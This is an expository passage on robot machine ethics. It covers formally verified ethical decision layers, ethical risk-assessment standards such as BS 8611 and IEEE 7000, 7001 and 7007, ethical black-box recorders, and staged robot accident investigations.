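The program has two rules. One simulates each available action and attaches the predicted outcomes for humans and for the robot. The other goes through a ranked list of actors, with humans above the robot, and filters the actions for each in turn. If A is the set of actions that remain, the filter for actor h keeps

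{a ∈ A : harm(h, a) ≤ harm(h, a′) for every a′ ∈ A}

where harm(h, a) is the total severity of the outcomes that action a would have for h. In an invented example with three actions, the filters work like this:

| Action | Harm to humans | Harm to robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 10 | 0 | Removed by the filter for humans |
| Block the human from the right | 4 | 10 | Removed by the filter for the robot |
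| Block the human from the left | 4 | 4 | Kept |

If several actions remain, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal. The engine adds up the harm to different humans, so it tends to minimise the number of people hurt.

A model checker needs a finite world, so the model represented the laboratory floor as a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans, H1 and H2, started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

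Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reached its goal. They could not prove that no human ever fell, because in some runs the hole lay directly between the robot and a human, and the robot would have fallen in before it got there. They therefore had the simulation tell the robot when a human was in danger and when it had a safe path to that human. They could then prove the following for each human h, where r is the robot:

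□[(B(r, danger(h)) ∧ B(r, path(h))) → □¬B(r, fallen(h))]

In words, if the robot ever believes that a human is in danger and that it can safely reach them, it never afterwards believes that they have fallen. (The brackets here follow Dennis and colleagues' explanation and differ from those in their printed formula.) The simulation gave the robot accurate information, so a simulated human whom the robot could reach did not fall.

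This holds for both humans, which is odd because a robot with two people to save should sometimes have to abandon one. Dennis and colleagues traced the result to the layout. The robot never had to choose between the humans because its first move always took it to the same far corner, and whenever both humans then moved at once, the hole was between the robot and H2.

Dennis and colleagues also exported the program to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. H1 never fell, but H2 fell with a probability of 0.71875. This is consistent with the proof, which covers what the robot does when it has a safe path but not how often it has one. The real e-puck saved at least one robot in about 58% of its runs, whereas the robot in the grid always saved H1. They attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, which the robot could cross in one step.

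Their other check is more useful because it doesn't depend on any layout. They gave the engine four abstract actions and let each have any combination of four outcomes: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. In every case, the engine selected an action predicted to put the human in the hole only if the other three were predicted to do the same.

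### An aircraft with only bad options

The same approach can cover several ethical principles at once. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applies it to ETHAN, a BDI program for an unmanned aircraft in an emergency. ETHAN assumes that engineers have already verified the aircraft's normal plans against the Rules of the Air. If none of those plans works, it gets new ones from a separate planner, which labels each with the ethical concerns it might breach.

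Every concern has a rank, and a higher number means a more serious breach. Suppose the aircraft is low on fuel and has no safe landing site:

| Landing site | Possible breaches, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

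ETHAN compares the most serious breaches first, which rules out the field with people. The worst breach at each of the other two sites has rank 4, but the power lines also involve a breach of rank 3, so ETHAN chooses the road.

Dennis and colleagues ran the model checker on a different emergency, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the turn doesn't work. The planner then offers a left turn, an emergency landing or a return to base. They let the other aircraft appear or vanish at any point and let each plan succeed or fail. In every run, if ETHAN chose a plan that breached some concern, each untried alternative breached one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took less than half a minute.

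In the later journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) claim only that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". The prototype's planners were written by hand for each scenario, so their labels were correct by design. If a real planner labelled a road as empty when a cyclist was on it, ETHAN could land there without contradicting anything the researchers had proved.

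*Formal Raising* (2026) describes a study by Ghosh and Smith that extended this work. They classified an unmanned aircraft's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, then used model checking to analyse its behaviour as the context changed and when several agents were involved.

### Asking for better options and recording the reasons

ETHAN's planner was imaginary, and the verified consequence engine was a rewritten copy. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues tied the proof much more closely to software on a real robot in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). They reused the two-Nao setup and Asimov-style rules from Vanderelst and Winfield's Ethical Layer, but wrote the ethical decision-making as a BDI agent in Python, which a translator converted into a form that AJPF could check.

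If all of the main controller's options would leave the human too close to danger, the layer calls a planning module to add three more options, which are the earliest point where the robot could intercept the human and two points further along the human's path. The layer then compares the options one law at a time, in order, instead of combining the scores into one number. Two options count as equal on a measure if both are good enough, which stops tiny differences from deciding the result.

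When the team repeated Vanderelst and Winfield's rescue experiment, two of the three interception points would have kept the human safe. Of those two, the layer chose the one that left the robot further from danger. The researchers took this explanation directly from the layer's log, which stores its beliefs, the rules it ran and the result of each comparison.

They also added a rule that favoured a longer wait at the meeting point, and shrank the danger zone. The robot then picked the other safe point and stood directly in the human's path, instead of approaching from the side as it had before.

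Bremner and colleagues proved one property for each of Asimov's laws. For the first law, they proved that whenever the layer selects a task, no alternative would have been significantly better for the human. With two tasks to compare, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took under a minute. With three tasks, they stopped the computer after a week.

The model checker had been exploring impossible cases, such as ones where task 1 was safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. The researchers excluded such loops, which distances in a real room can't produce. This left 1,708,076 states, and the proofs took between 64 and 76 hours each.

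Bremner and colleagues consider it sufficient to check the layer with three tasks because the planning module adds three. But in the trial the layer compared five, including the controller's two. The result very probably holds for five, since the layer compares tasks in pairs, but the model checker didn't establish this. The proofs also apply to a translation of the Python code, so they depend on the translator being correct. Bremner and colleagues describe the system as the first formally verified ethical robot, and add in a footnote that this was in a simple laboratory scenario.

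### Following rules, knowing facts and having the right rules

Anyone deciding whether to trust a robot like this needs to know three things:

- whether the program follows its rules;
- whether its beliefs match the world;
- whether its rules are right.

The proofs show only that the program follows its rules. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a robot in an unpredictable world will always do the right thing, but say "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons". Those reasons may still include a false belief.

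BDI agents have some protection against false beliefs. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) explains that they check new information for logical conflicts with what they already believe. This check could catch a report that the same child is in two rooms, but not a failure to notice a child behind the sofa, because that failure creates no contradiction. Engineers need physical tests to find errors like that. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris. Its requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation, but tests on real hardware showed its limitations.

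A program can also follow a bad rule perfectly. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give the example of a smart home that had to get people out of a fire at night. It followed a version of the principle of double effect, which forbids using a harmful effect as the means to a good one. The designers had given "lights on" a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10. People needed the lights to find their way out, but the rule forbade turning them on because that would use a harmful effect to make people safe. The house would have left them in the fire.

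Each part of that design looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it. The fault shows up if someone tests the rules against a case with an obvious answer, such as "the house always evacuates people in a fire, day or night". A model checker can run such a test, but people have to supply the case and the answer. The team couldn't agree on how to repair the rule. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate result of having the lights on, not as a means to the escape.

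ETHAN's published code has a similar problem. In one example, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and it can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry on towards a manned aircraft. The paper's text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as the worst outcome, but the printed code lists the ranks in reverse. A program with those ranks would head for the manned aircraft, and a proof that it always picks the lowest-ranked breach would still succeed. This is probably a printing error, but in a real aircraft it would be deadly. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating formal properties into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can check them, but those people would also need to see the ranks.

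### When a learned model supplies the beliefs

A modern robot would probably use a neural network to detect whether a child is near. Engineers can still prove that the robot stops whenever the network reports a child. Farrell and colleagues call this the assumption/guarantee style, in which a specification lists what the system assumes and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The proof covers only the guarantee, so engineers have to support the assumption with other evidence.

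The evidence a checking layer relies on may be poor. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut trained a classifier to recognise ethically sensitive actions, and it missed about a third of them. A rule-based layer proven to block every action the classifier flagged would still let the missed ones through.

Researchers can verify some properties of the network itself. They often try to prove that small changes to an image won't change the network's answer, although that answer could still be wrong. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow pipes or cables. Its developers verified the neural networks that interpret the sonar images, as well as aspects of the whole loop from sensing to movement. They also developed ways to account for uncertainty about the surroundings while the vehicle is working. Farrell and colleagues still list that uncertainty, and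 the vehicle's incomplete view of its surroundings, as open problems.

*Formal Raising* proposes starting earlier, by applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development. Another option is to monitor the assumptions while the robot works. Bremner and colleagues describe a method that uses one written list of assumptions to build both the model checker's artificial world and a monitor for the real robot. If the real world breaks an assumption, the monitor can trigger a response, such as switching the robot to a more cautious mode. It could detect a child who seems to jump five metres in a tenth of a second, but not one who never appears in the data.

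Benjumea and colleagues argue that a verified safety agent preserves critical safety properties even if the navigation software it supervises is unreliable. This is true only if the agent has reliable information of its own. In their prototype, the agent and the navigation software shared one laser scanner, so neither would detect a pane of glass that the laser missed. The researchers plan to give each its own computer and sensors in the final version, which would help most if the two used different kinds of sensors.

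## Standards for finding and reducing ethical risks

The smart home that kept its lights off during a fire correctly followed faulty rules. Its designers might have noticed the fault if they had worked through what could go wrong, and for whom, before writing any code. Ethical standards set out procedures for doing this. They may lead to a new control rule, or to a decision to leave out a function or not to use the robot at all.

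BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, is probably the oldest of these standards. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) say they believe it was the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the first edition, *Robots and robotic devices*, in April 2016 and replaced it in March 2023.

### Extending machine safety to ethical harm

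In BS 8611, an ethical harm is anything likely to damage people's mental well-being or the well-being of society and the environment. Examples include stress, embarrassment and humiliation. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. Ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often people meet the hazard and how severe it is. Physical dangers also count as ethical hazards, because a robot arm that swings past someone's face can frighten them without touching them. However, BS 8611 leaves the detail of physical safety to other standards (BSI, 2023).

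The method comes from ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machinery. Engineers list the hazards, judge each risk and then choose measures in a fixed order. They first try to design the hazard out. If that isn't practical, they add safeguards. They then tell users about any danger that remains.

Suppose a care home wants a robot to notice when a resident gets out of bed at night, but its camera might film her undressing. The designers could remove the hazard by using a pressure mat instead of a camera. They could also add a safeguard, such as a shutter that closes while she undresses, or provide information, such as a notice on the door. It makes sense to consider the measures in that order because the mat protects her privacy even if the software fails and nobody reads the notice.

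*BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a review for machine builders, goes through the first edition of the standard clause by clause. Under the standard, designers should make each ethical risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and as a general principle the risk should be no higher than if a person did the same thing.

The core of the standard is a table of 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, loss of privacy and addiction to a robot. This is one row, in paraphrase:

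| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The robot trusts a person it shouldn't |
| Risk | Malicious or inadequate human control |
| Measure | A model of appropriate human control |
| Comment | The robot should be able to reach a state that is safe for its other tasks |
| How to check | Software verification and expert guidance |

For a care robot, this might mean handing over medicine only to a nurse it recognises. The row is a useful prompt, but engineers can't build "appropriate human control" until someone decides who may give which orders.

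The standard lists six ways to check a measure: validating it with users, verifying the software, asking experts, assessing the economic and social effects, assessing the legal position, and running compliance tests. Verification checks that the robot meets its specification, for example by model checking, while validation checks that it does what its users expect, and the result may differ from one user to another.

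The first edition also discusses an "ethical verification system", which works independently of the main control system and monitors the ethical outcomes of its actions. It resembles a checking layer, although monitoring alone wouldn't stop an action. A robot could have several of these systems, such as one for privacy and one for the environment, but designers would have to settle any conflicts between them.

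The 2023 edition updated the hazard table and the clauses on ethical guidelines and on verification and validation, to help users identify ethical risks better. BSI's project page, *Robots and robotic devices*, explains that new types of robot, with new hazards, had appeared since 2016. It also warns that the listed measures may not be enough in every situation. The page still has a form for comments on a revision, but it describes the same changes as the 2023 edition, so it doesn't appear to concern a third edition.

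### A fictional teddy bear and a real toy

Winfield and Winkle tried out ethical risk assessment on RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear. It recognises a child's face, talks through an online chatbot, crawls, and lets parents watch and speak through it. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, added an assessment of Purrble, a soft toy already on sale. Purrble has a fast, anxious heartbeat that slows when a child strokes it, which is meant to calm the child as well. These are some of the hazards they listed:

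| Robot | Hazard | Level | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTed | The child believes it has feelings for her | Medium | Avoid language that suggests feelings |
| RoboTed | The child can't tell when her parents are listening | High | Notify her, and use the parents' voices in that mode |
| RoboTed | Parents come to rely on it to mind the child | High | Remove the function |
| Purrble | The child becomes anxious when it isn't available | Medium | Limit time with it and show when the battery is low |
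| Purrble | Children who share it spread disease | Medium | Make the fur removable and washable |

Purrble collects no data and has no network connection, so the assessors found no privacy or security risks. Its program is little more than a counter that gains a point when the child touches its back and loses 20 when she turns it upside down. Children imagine Purrble's emotions themselves, so careful wording in a chatbot would not be enough to stop a child from believing that a robot loves her.

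The risk levels in *RoboTed* reflect only likelihood, although BS 8611's definition of risk also includes severity. Tripping over the bear and an overheating battery are both rated "medium", even though a battery fire could kill a family.

### A robot cat for a woman with dementia

Winfield and colleagues say Purrble would need another assessment before anyone offered it to a different group of users. The following example is invented but adapts several of the hazards they identified.

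A care home is considering a robot cat for a woman with moderate dementia. The cat purrs, chats, follows her around with a camera, and lets her daughter listen and speak through it from home. A team scores likelihood and severity separately:

| Hazard | Whom it affects | Likelihood | Severity | Measures | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She believes the cat is alive and loves her | Her and her family | High | Medium | The cat never claims to have feelings, and staff agree how to answer her questions | It still looks and purrs like a cat |
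| She panics when the cat is charging or broken | Her and the night staff | Medium | High | An early battery warning, a spare cat and regular breaks | The spare may not comfort her |
| The camera films her washing | Her | High | High | The camera switches off in the bathroom | The microphone still picks up sounds |
| Her daughter overhears something private | Her, her daughter and other residents | High | High | Remove remote listening | Her daughter has one fewer way to check on her |
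| Staff visit less because she seems content | Her | Medium | High | Staff keep to a visiting schedule | A home short of staff may abandon it |

Deception is the hardest of these risks to judge, because a robot cat that didn't purr would be less deceptive but might also be less comforting. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) notes that the risk may be especially high when people with dementia use robots that resemble humans or animals. But *Assessing and addressing ethical risk from anthropomorphism and deception* (Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies which found that human-like qualities were important to how well an assistive robot worked and posed relatively little ethical risk.

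*The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) describes research on robot pets in nursing homes. People worried beforehand that residents would believe the pets were real, but most were comfortable with the pets after seeing them in use. This suggests that families and staff might accept them, but it doesn't show what the residents would have wanted.

The standard compares a robot with a human, and human carers tell white lies to people with dementia, so some deception by a robot might be acceptable. But a robot probably can't judge, as a good carer can, whether a lie will comfort or hurt someone. A sensible compromise is to let the robot cat purr but never have it say "I love you".

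Some of the measures become control rules. The bathroom rule could be a SLEEC rule that keeps the camera off "unless she has fallen". The robot can't see a fall with its camera off, so the team would need another trigger for the exception, such as a cry for help or a floor sensor. The ban on claiming feelings is also a control rule, and a checking layer could apply it to each sentence before the cat speaks.

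Staff training covers what to say when the woman asks if the robot cat is alive, and why staff should still visit a resident who seems happy. A label or light can show visitors that the cat has a camera. BS 8611 warns that some users can't read or understand such information, and she may forget a notice within a minute, so the label protects her much less than it protects visitors.

Removing remote listening is a decision not to deploy one function. The home might reject the cat entirely if it frightened the woman, or if managers planned to use it as a reason to cut staff. But *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* also lists failing to use a beneficial robot as a hazard. If the woman is lonely and the cat would help, the team should weigh the harm of rejecting it as it would any other harm.

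### From what people value to what engineers build

BS 8611 begins with possible harms, whereas IEEE 7000 begins with what people value, including what the system could do for them. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, explain the method. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the project that wrote the standard, so theirs is an insider's account. In outline, a team goes through these steps:

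1. *Prepare.* Managers commit time and money, and a Value Lead guides the work. This person needs to know both ethics and engineering, but isn't solely responsible for the system's ethics.
2. *Describe the system.* The team writes down how people would use it and brings together a wide group of those it would affect.
3. *Ask about values.* The group considers which values the system would help or harm if many people used it, how it would affect their character in the long run, and which principles the team thinks society must preserve. These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. If the local culture has another ethical tradition, the team can add a fourth question.
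4. *Group the answers.* The team identifies core values, such as privacy, and the more specific qualities that support or undermine them, such as informed consent. It then uses law and philosophy to fill gaps in what people said.
5. *Rank the core values.* Executives and representatives of the people affected use seven criteria, including whether the organisation treats people merely as a means and whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking.
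6. *Write ethical value requirements.* The team turns each pair of value and quality into a requirement, makes it specific enough to test, and records it in a Value Register.
7. *Derive the measures.* Some requirements call for a change in the organisation. Others lead, through an analysis of risks, to requirements for the system itself.

For the robot cat, the core value might be human company, and one of its qualities might be regular visits. An ethical value requirement could be that staff spend at least as much time with the woman as before, measured over a month. The engineers could derive a system requirement from this, such as having the cat suggest going to the lounge after 45 minutes of play. The managers would have an organisational requirement to keep the same number of staff on each shift, because the engineers' work would achieve little without it.

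Spiekermann and Winkler warn that a ready-made list of values can narrow what people notice. They describe students who studied a system for tracking customers inside a fashion shop. One group, which had read a list that included privacy, chose privacy as the most important issue. Another group, which hadn't read the list but had visited the shop and talked to older customers, chose helpfulness. The visit alone could explain the difference, so the example is weak evidence against lists and a better argument for talking to customers.

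Spiekermann and Winkler say that the method doesn't treat core values as trade-offs, but its ranking step still determines which values get priority in development. A fixed ranking can't put privacy first while someone is washing and safety first if she falls, so the team would still have to write rules with exceptions.

### A shared vocabulary for norms and violations

IEEE 7007-2021 gives developers ontologies for describing norms, ethical violations and responsibility in robots. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines concepts and the logical relations between them. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), written while the standard was still in development, says that the standard's ontologies contain concepts, definitions and axioms at different levels of abstraction.

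A simplified axiom, invented here for illustration, might define a violation like this:

Violates(r, n) if Applies(n, r) ∧ Forbids(n, a) ∧ Does(r, a)

A robot violates a norm if the norm applies to it and it does something the norm forbids. Another axiom could connect each violation to the person or company responsible for it.

Suppose the robot cat's camera switches on in the bathroom after the woman falls. This violates the privacy norm only if the norm still applies during an emergency. The axiom helps two teams see that they disagree about whether the norm applies, rather than about what the robot did. It doesn't settle which team is right, because a vocabulary can describe a bad norm as precisely as a good one.

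*On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) sorts technical standards into five types. BS 8611 is an example of guidelines, which offer general information or options. IEEE 7007 seems closest to a definition, which fixes terminology. A company could use IEEE 7007 to record the results of a BS 8611 assessment, but not to replace the assessment.

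### What happened when teams used the standards

*Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* (Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues, 2022) describes the use of BS 8611 in PfleKoRo, a German project to build a robot that helps nurses reposition and hold bedridden patients. The researchers held focus groups with 16 nurses, interviewed eight patients and relatives, and added risks from the literature and experts. They then entered the risks in the project's main risk analysis and the measures to reduce them in the engineers' list of requirements, with a method for checking each one.

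At the end of the focus groups, the nurses named the issues they considered most urgent. Safety received ten mentions, the effort of using the robot eight, its frightening appearance five, and privacy only one. Six of the eight patients and relatives raised concerns about the robot's effect on staffing, such as the fear that managers would count it as a member of staff. Anyone using only the standard's best-known examples, such as deception and privacy, might have begun with less urgent issues.

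The participants also missed the risk that the robot might misjudge the position of a patient's leg if the patient had black skin. The researchers added this risk from the literature, and it led to a requirement that the robot work equally well with different skin colours, accents and voices. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that an assessment changed what engineers were supposed to build. The researchers had not yet evaluated a prototype, so the study can't show whether the finished robot met the requirement.

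Nurses suggested giving the robot a name and making it look less industrial so that it would frighten patients less, but the project's requirements limited human-like design to avoid deception. Nielsen and colleagues found the standard's structure helpful, but it offered few concrete methods and left them to work out how to involve users. They required interviewees to have sufficient cognitive skills, which would exclude many people with dementia.

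In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023) studied a robot being introduced to a hospital's radiology department. They first used an ethics canvas, a worksheet for thinking through how a technology affects people. With it they identified 49 likely effects on the people involved, 11 ways failure or misuse could affect the service, and eight measures. They then used BS 8611 to identify nine high-likelihood risks, which led to eight more measures. Half the measures came from the second method, which is a good reason not to rely on one alone.

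Who takes part in a risk assessment also matters. In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) adapted a workshop method from safety engineering to look for the ethical hazards of assistive robots. They report that suitably diverse groups identified a range of hazards effectively. Winfield and colleagues likewise credit their mix of specialists with finding indirect risks, such as other children bullying a child because Purrble has come to symbolise mental health problems.

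The evidence for IEEE 7000 mostly concerns its early steps. In three case studies, each participant identified 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students listed 54 possible harms to values and 63 benefits. The standard's questions produced many answers, but these counts do not measure whether the products improved.

It is hard to tell how widely companies use BS 8611, because it contains only guidance and nobody can claim to comply with it. In 2022, Nielsen and colleagues knew of no earlier published accounts of its use in nursing or healthcare. Menon and Rainer (2025) describe the identification of ethical hazards as still largely unexplored.

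### Objections to ethical standards

These standards are voluntary, so the companies that most need them can ignore them unless a law or contract requires their use. A hospital can refuse to buy a robot that has not had an ethical risk assessment, but the maker may still find the measures too expensive. Winfield and colleagues accept that applying all of them could make a toy harder to sell, and leave open whether companies would earn an adequate return. They see value in a quality mark, which would help responsible makers attract customers.

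BS 8611 is also behind a paywall. One shop lists the 30-page standard, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), at €236.17 before tax. That is a small expense for a robot maker, given that the focus groups in PfleKoRo alone took 32 hours of nurses' time, not counting analysis. But a resident's family that wants to check a maker's assessment against the standard would have to pay the same price, which makes public scrutiny harder.

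Critics also worry that firms dominate the writing of standards. According to BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation*, experts from the robotics, manufacturing and engineering industries worked on BS 8611 with safety experts, scientists, academics, ethicists and philosophers. This group is broader than the critics suggest, but the list doesn't mention nurses, patients or people who live with care robots. BSI invites public comments on its proposals, but commenting gives people much less influence than sitting on the committee.

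The objection to scoring is stronger. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as trusting a robot too much, so scoring them can produce a ranking that has no real basis. Suppose a team scores low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, and multiplies likelihood by severity. A risk that is medium on both gets 4, and an unlikely but severe one gets 3. If the team instead scores severity as 1, 3 and 10, the first risk gets 6 and the second gets 10, so the ranking reverses even though the robot hasn't changed.

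BS 8611 allows teams to analyse risks in words, so they don't have to multiply likelihood by severity. Rough levels of each are still useful for deciding what to discuss first, as long as teams don't stop discussing a severe harm because its combined score is low.

The most serious objection is that these standards prescribe a process without evidence that it leads to better robots. Published studies mostly count risks and measures, but a long list could mean either that the team was careful or that the robot is dangerous. User validation partly answers the objection, because it tests the robot with the people who will live with it. A better test would be to introduce the robot cat in several care homes, assess it fully beforehand in only half of them, and compare how often residents became distressed or lost contact with other people. This would be expensive, but distress and visits are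 much easier to count than trust or dignity.

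## Recording decisions and assigning responsibility

An ethical risk assessment identifies possible harms before a robot goes into use. If the robot harms someone anyway, people need to find out what happened and who should be held responsible. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, work through an imaginary case. Rose lives in a retirement complex with a care robot that is meant to call for help if she falls. She climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard, slips, and falls to the kitchen floor, too weak to make herself heard more than two metres away. When a neighbour finds her, the robot is wandering around the flat and hasn't called anyone.

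The investigators find several causes. The robot relied on a wireless hub for data from sensors around the flat, and the connection kept failing. A cleaner regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged the robot's own sensors. The robot had detected the lost connection and asked for help out loud, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem. She had also forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet.

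Suppose a maker built the robot, an integrator connected it to the hub, the retirement complex operated it, and a rule author decided that the robot should ask its user for help if the connection failed. To answer for their part in what happened, each needs to know what the robot detected, what it decided and why, and who made the choices behind that decision. Rose deserves an explanation too, but a file of sensor readings would be useless to her.

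### Different explanations for different people

The standard IEEE 7001-2021 sets separate levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*. The IEEE later ratified it, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). The draft defines transparency as passing on honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form meaningful to the recipient.

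Each group has a scale from 0 to 5. An assessor doesn't try to measure how well people understand the robot, only whether it has the feature that a level requires. In shortened form, these are the draft's levels for two of the groups:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the scene before and during an accident |
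| 2 | The manual is an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log stores sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs, with times |
| 3 | The robot can answer "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The robot can answer "what would you do if…?" | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Investigators also get tools for visualising the log |

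Winfield and colleagues scored RoboTed, the imaginary teddy bear from the earlier risk assessment. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, because parents get a manual and the family gets an interactive online guide. It reaches level 2 for investigators, but only because the risk assessment had led the designers to add a data log.

If the bear frightened a child by crawling towards her at night, investigators could look up what its sensors detected, whether anyone gave it a command and how its legs moved. They might still not learn why it set off, since a level 2 log doesn't have to include decisions. The child's parents couldn't ask the bear either, because that would require level 3 for users.

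A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a care robot with a good manual and no log would comply. Winfield and colleagues say that it would be misleading to state only that a system complies, and that a proper description should give the result for each group. They want an ethical risk assessment to determine which levels a robot needs.

The levels also can't measure whether an explanation is useful. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. The standard's working group debated whether a plain log is enough or whether people need it put in context, since a system can misinterpret its own behaviour.

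### A flight recorder for robots

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record what the robot senses and its relevant internal state. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the record should include the state of the robot's ethical governor, but leaves open exactly what to record, how often, for how long and how to protect people's privacy.

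A draft open standard, which anyone can read and use without paying, later answered some of these questions. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, suggest these default rates:

| Data | When the box records it |
|---|---|
| Motor movements and short-range sensors | Every 2 seconds |
| Camera pictures | Every 10 seconds, or less often |
| Commands from the user and the robot's replies | Whenever they occur |

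The box can also store sound clips, the battery level, the Wi-Fi status, and each decision as a number with an optional reason. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) gives the example `[2, 40, "avoid obstacle right"]`, where 2 means "turn left" and 40 is the angle in degrees. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

The default sampling rate of once every two seconds is too slow for some robots. The e-puck that kept switching between two rescues reconsidered its choice every half second. A black box sampling at the default rate would have recorded one in four of those decisions and could have missed the switching altogether.

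The draft is also very permissive. In the records of what the robot does, only the label, size, times and checksum (a number for detecting corrupted data) are compulsory, so a box could conform while storing nothing about the robot's sensors, movements or decisions. This flexibility accommodates very different robots, but a buyer would need to ask which optional fields the maker had used.

Data may flow only from the robot to the box, so that a fault in the box can't affect the robot. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its own box to answer "why did you just do that?"

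Modern flight recorders store more than 1,000 parameters and typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data in a unit built to survive a crash. The draft for robots covers only software, which could run on the robot's own computer and be lost with it in a fire. But the draft does include a place to record the reasons for a robot's decisions. The software would also record people in their homes, who haven't agreed to be monitored as pilots have.

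In the draft's example, a camera picture takes up 307,200 bytes. One picture every 10 seconds comes to about 2.7 gigabytes a day, so a cheap memory card could hold more than a week of pictures of Rose, including some of her getting dressed. Storing only a label such as "person on floor" and deleting the picture would protect her privacy much better, but investigators could not tell if the label was wrong.

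Recording also raises the question of who may see the data. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) describes a proposal to put recorders in all autonomous systems, even robot lawnmowers, and to make companies publish the recordings and what they learn from interviews. Independent analysts could then find faults that the company had missed. This seems reasonable for a lawnmower, but publishing Rose's data would cause further harm.

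The same proposal would help courts decide who is liable. Aviation separates safety investigations from decisions about liability. Safety investigators may use what they collect only to improve safety, so that people can admit mistakes without fear of punishment. Rose's cleaner might be much less open about the disinfectant if she could lose her job over her answer. A sensible compromise would let courts see the machine's records, under strict limits, but not what witnesses told the safety investigators.

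### Staged accidents with real robots

The RoboTIPS project, run by researchers in Bristol and Oxford, tested the box by staging accidents with volunteers. The investigators, also volunteers, didn't know the script and had to work from witnesses, the robot and its log.

The project first acted out Rose's accident with a Pepper robot and a man in the role of Rose. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) reports that investigators in the pilot correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident from the log and some unreliable testimony. RoboTIPS reports the same result for the full version in July 2022. In June 2023, it staged an investigation into a robot toy dog to which a young girl had become unhealthily attached. The team gave investigators the log and access to the witnesses, without acting out the harm to the girl. The investigators found the cause of the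 dog's odd behaviour, which the script attributed partly to a software virus.

The most informative trial took place in February 2024. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated accident involving Paul, a warehouse worker who wears a powered frame that helps his arms lift boxes. He scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then carries on alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. The frame's data recorder logged 12 values once a second: muscle signals and the resulting decisions, plus the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

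The investigators were confident about the second accident. All the values dropped to zero when Paul fell, which indicated that the frame had lost power. His statement that it stopped responding supports this. A fault in the recording electronics might also produce zeros, so the statement was worth having. The log couldn't explain why the power failed. (The organisers had disconnected it.)

The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the frame's arms during the scuffle, which was in Paul's favour. But they had little confidence in this evidence because a real, unplanned fault had kept the muscle signals out of the log. They recommended an alarm for failed muscle sensors and a design that can't freeze under load.

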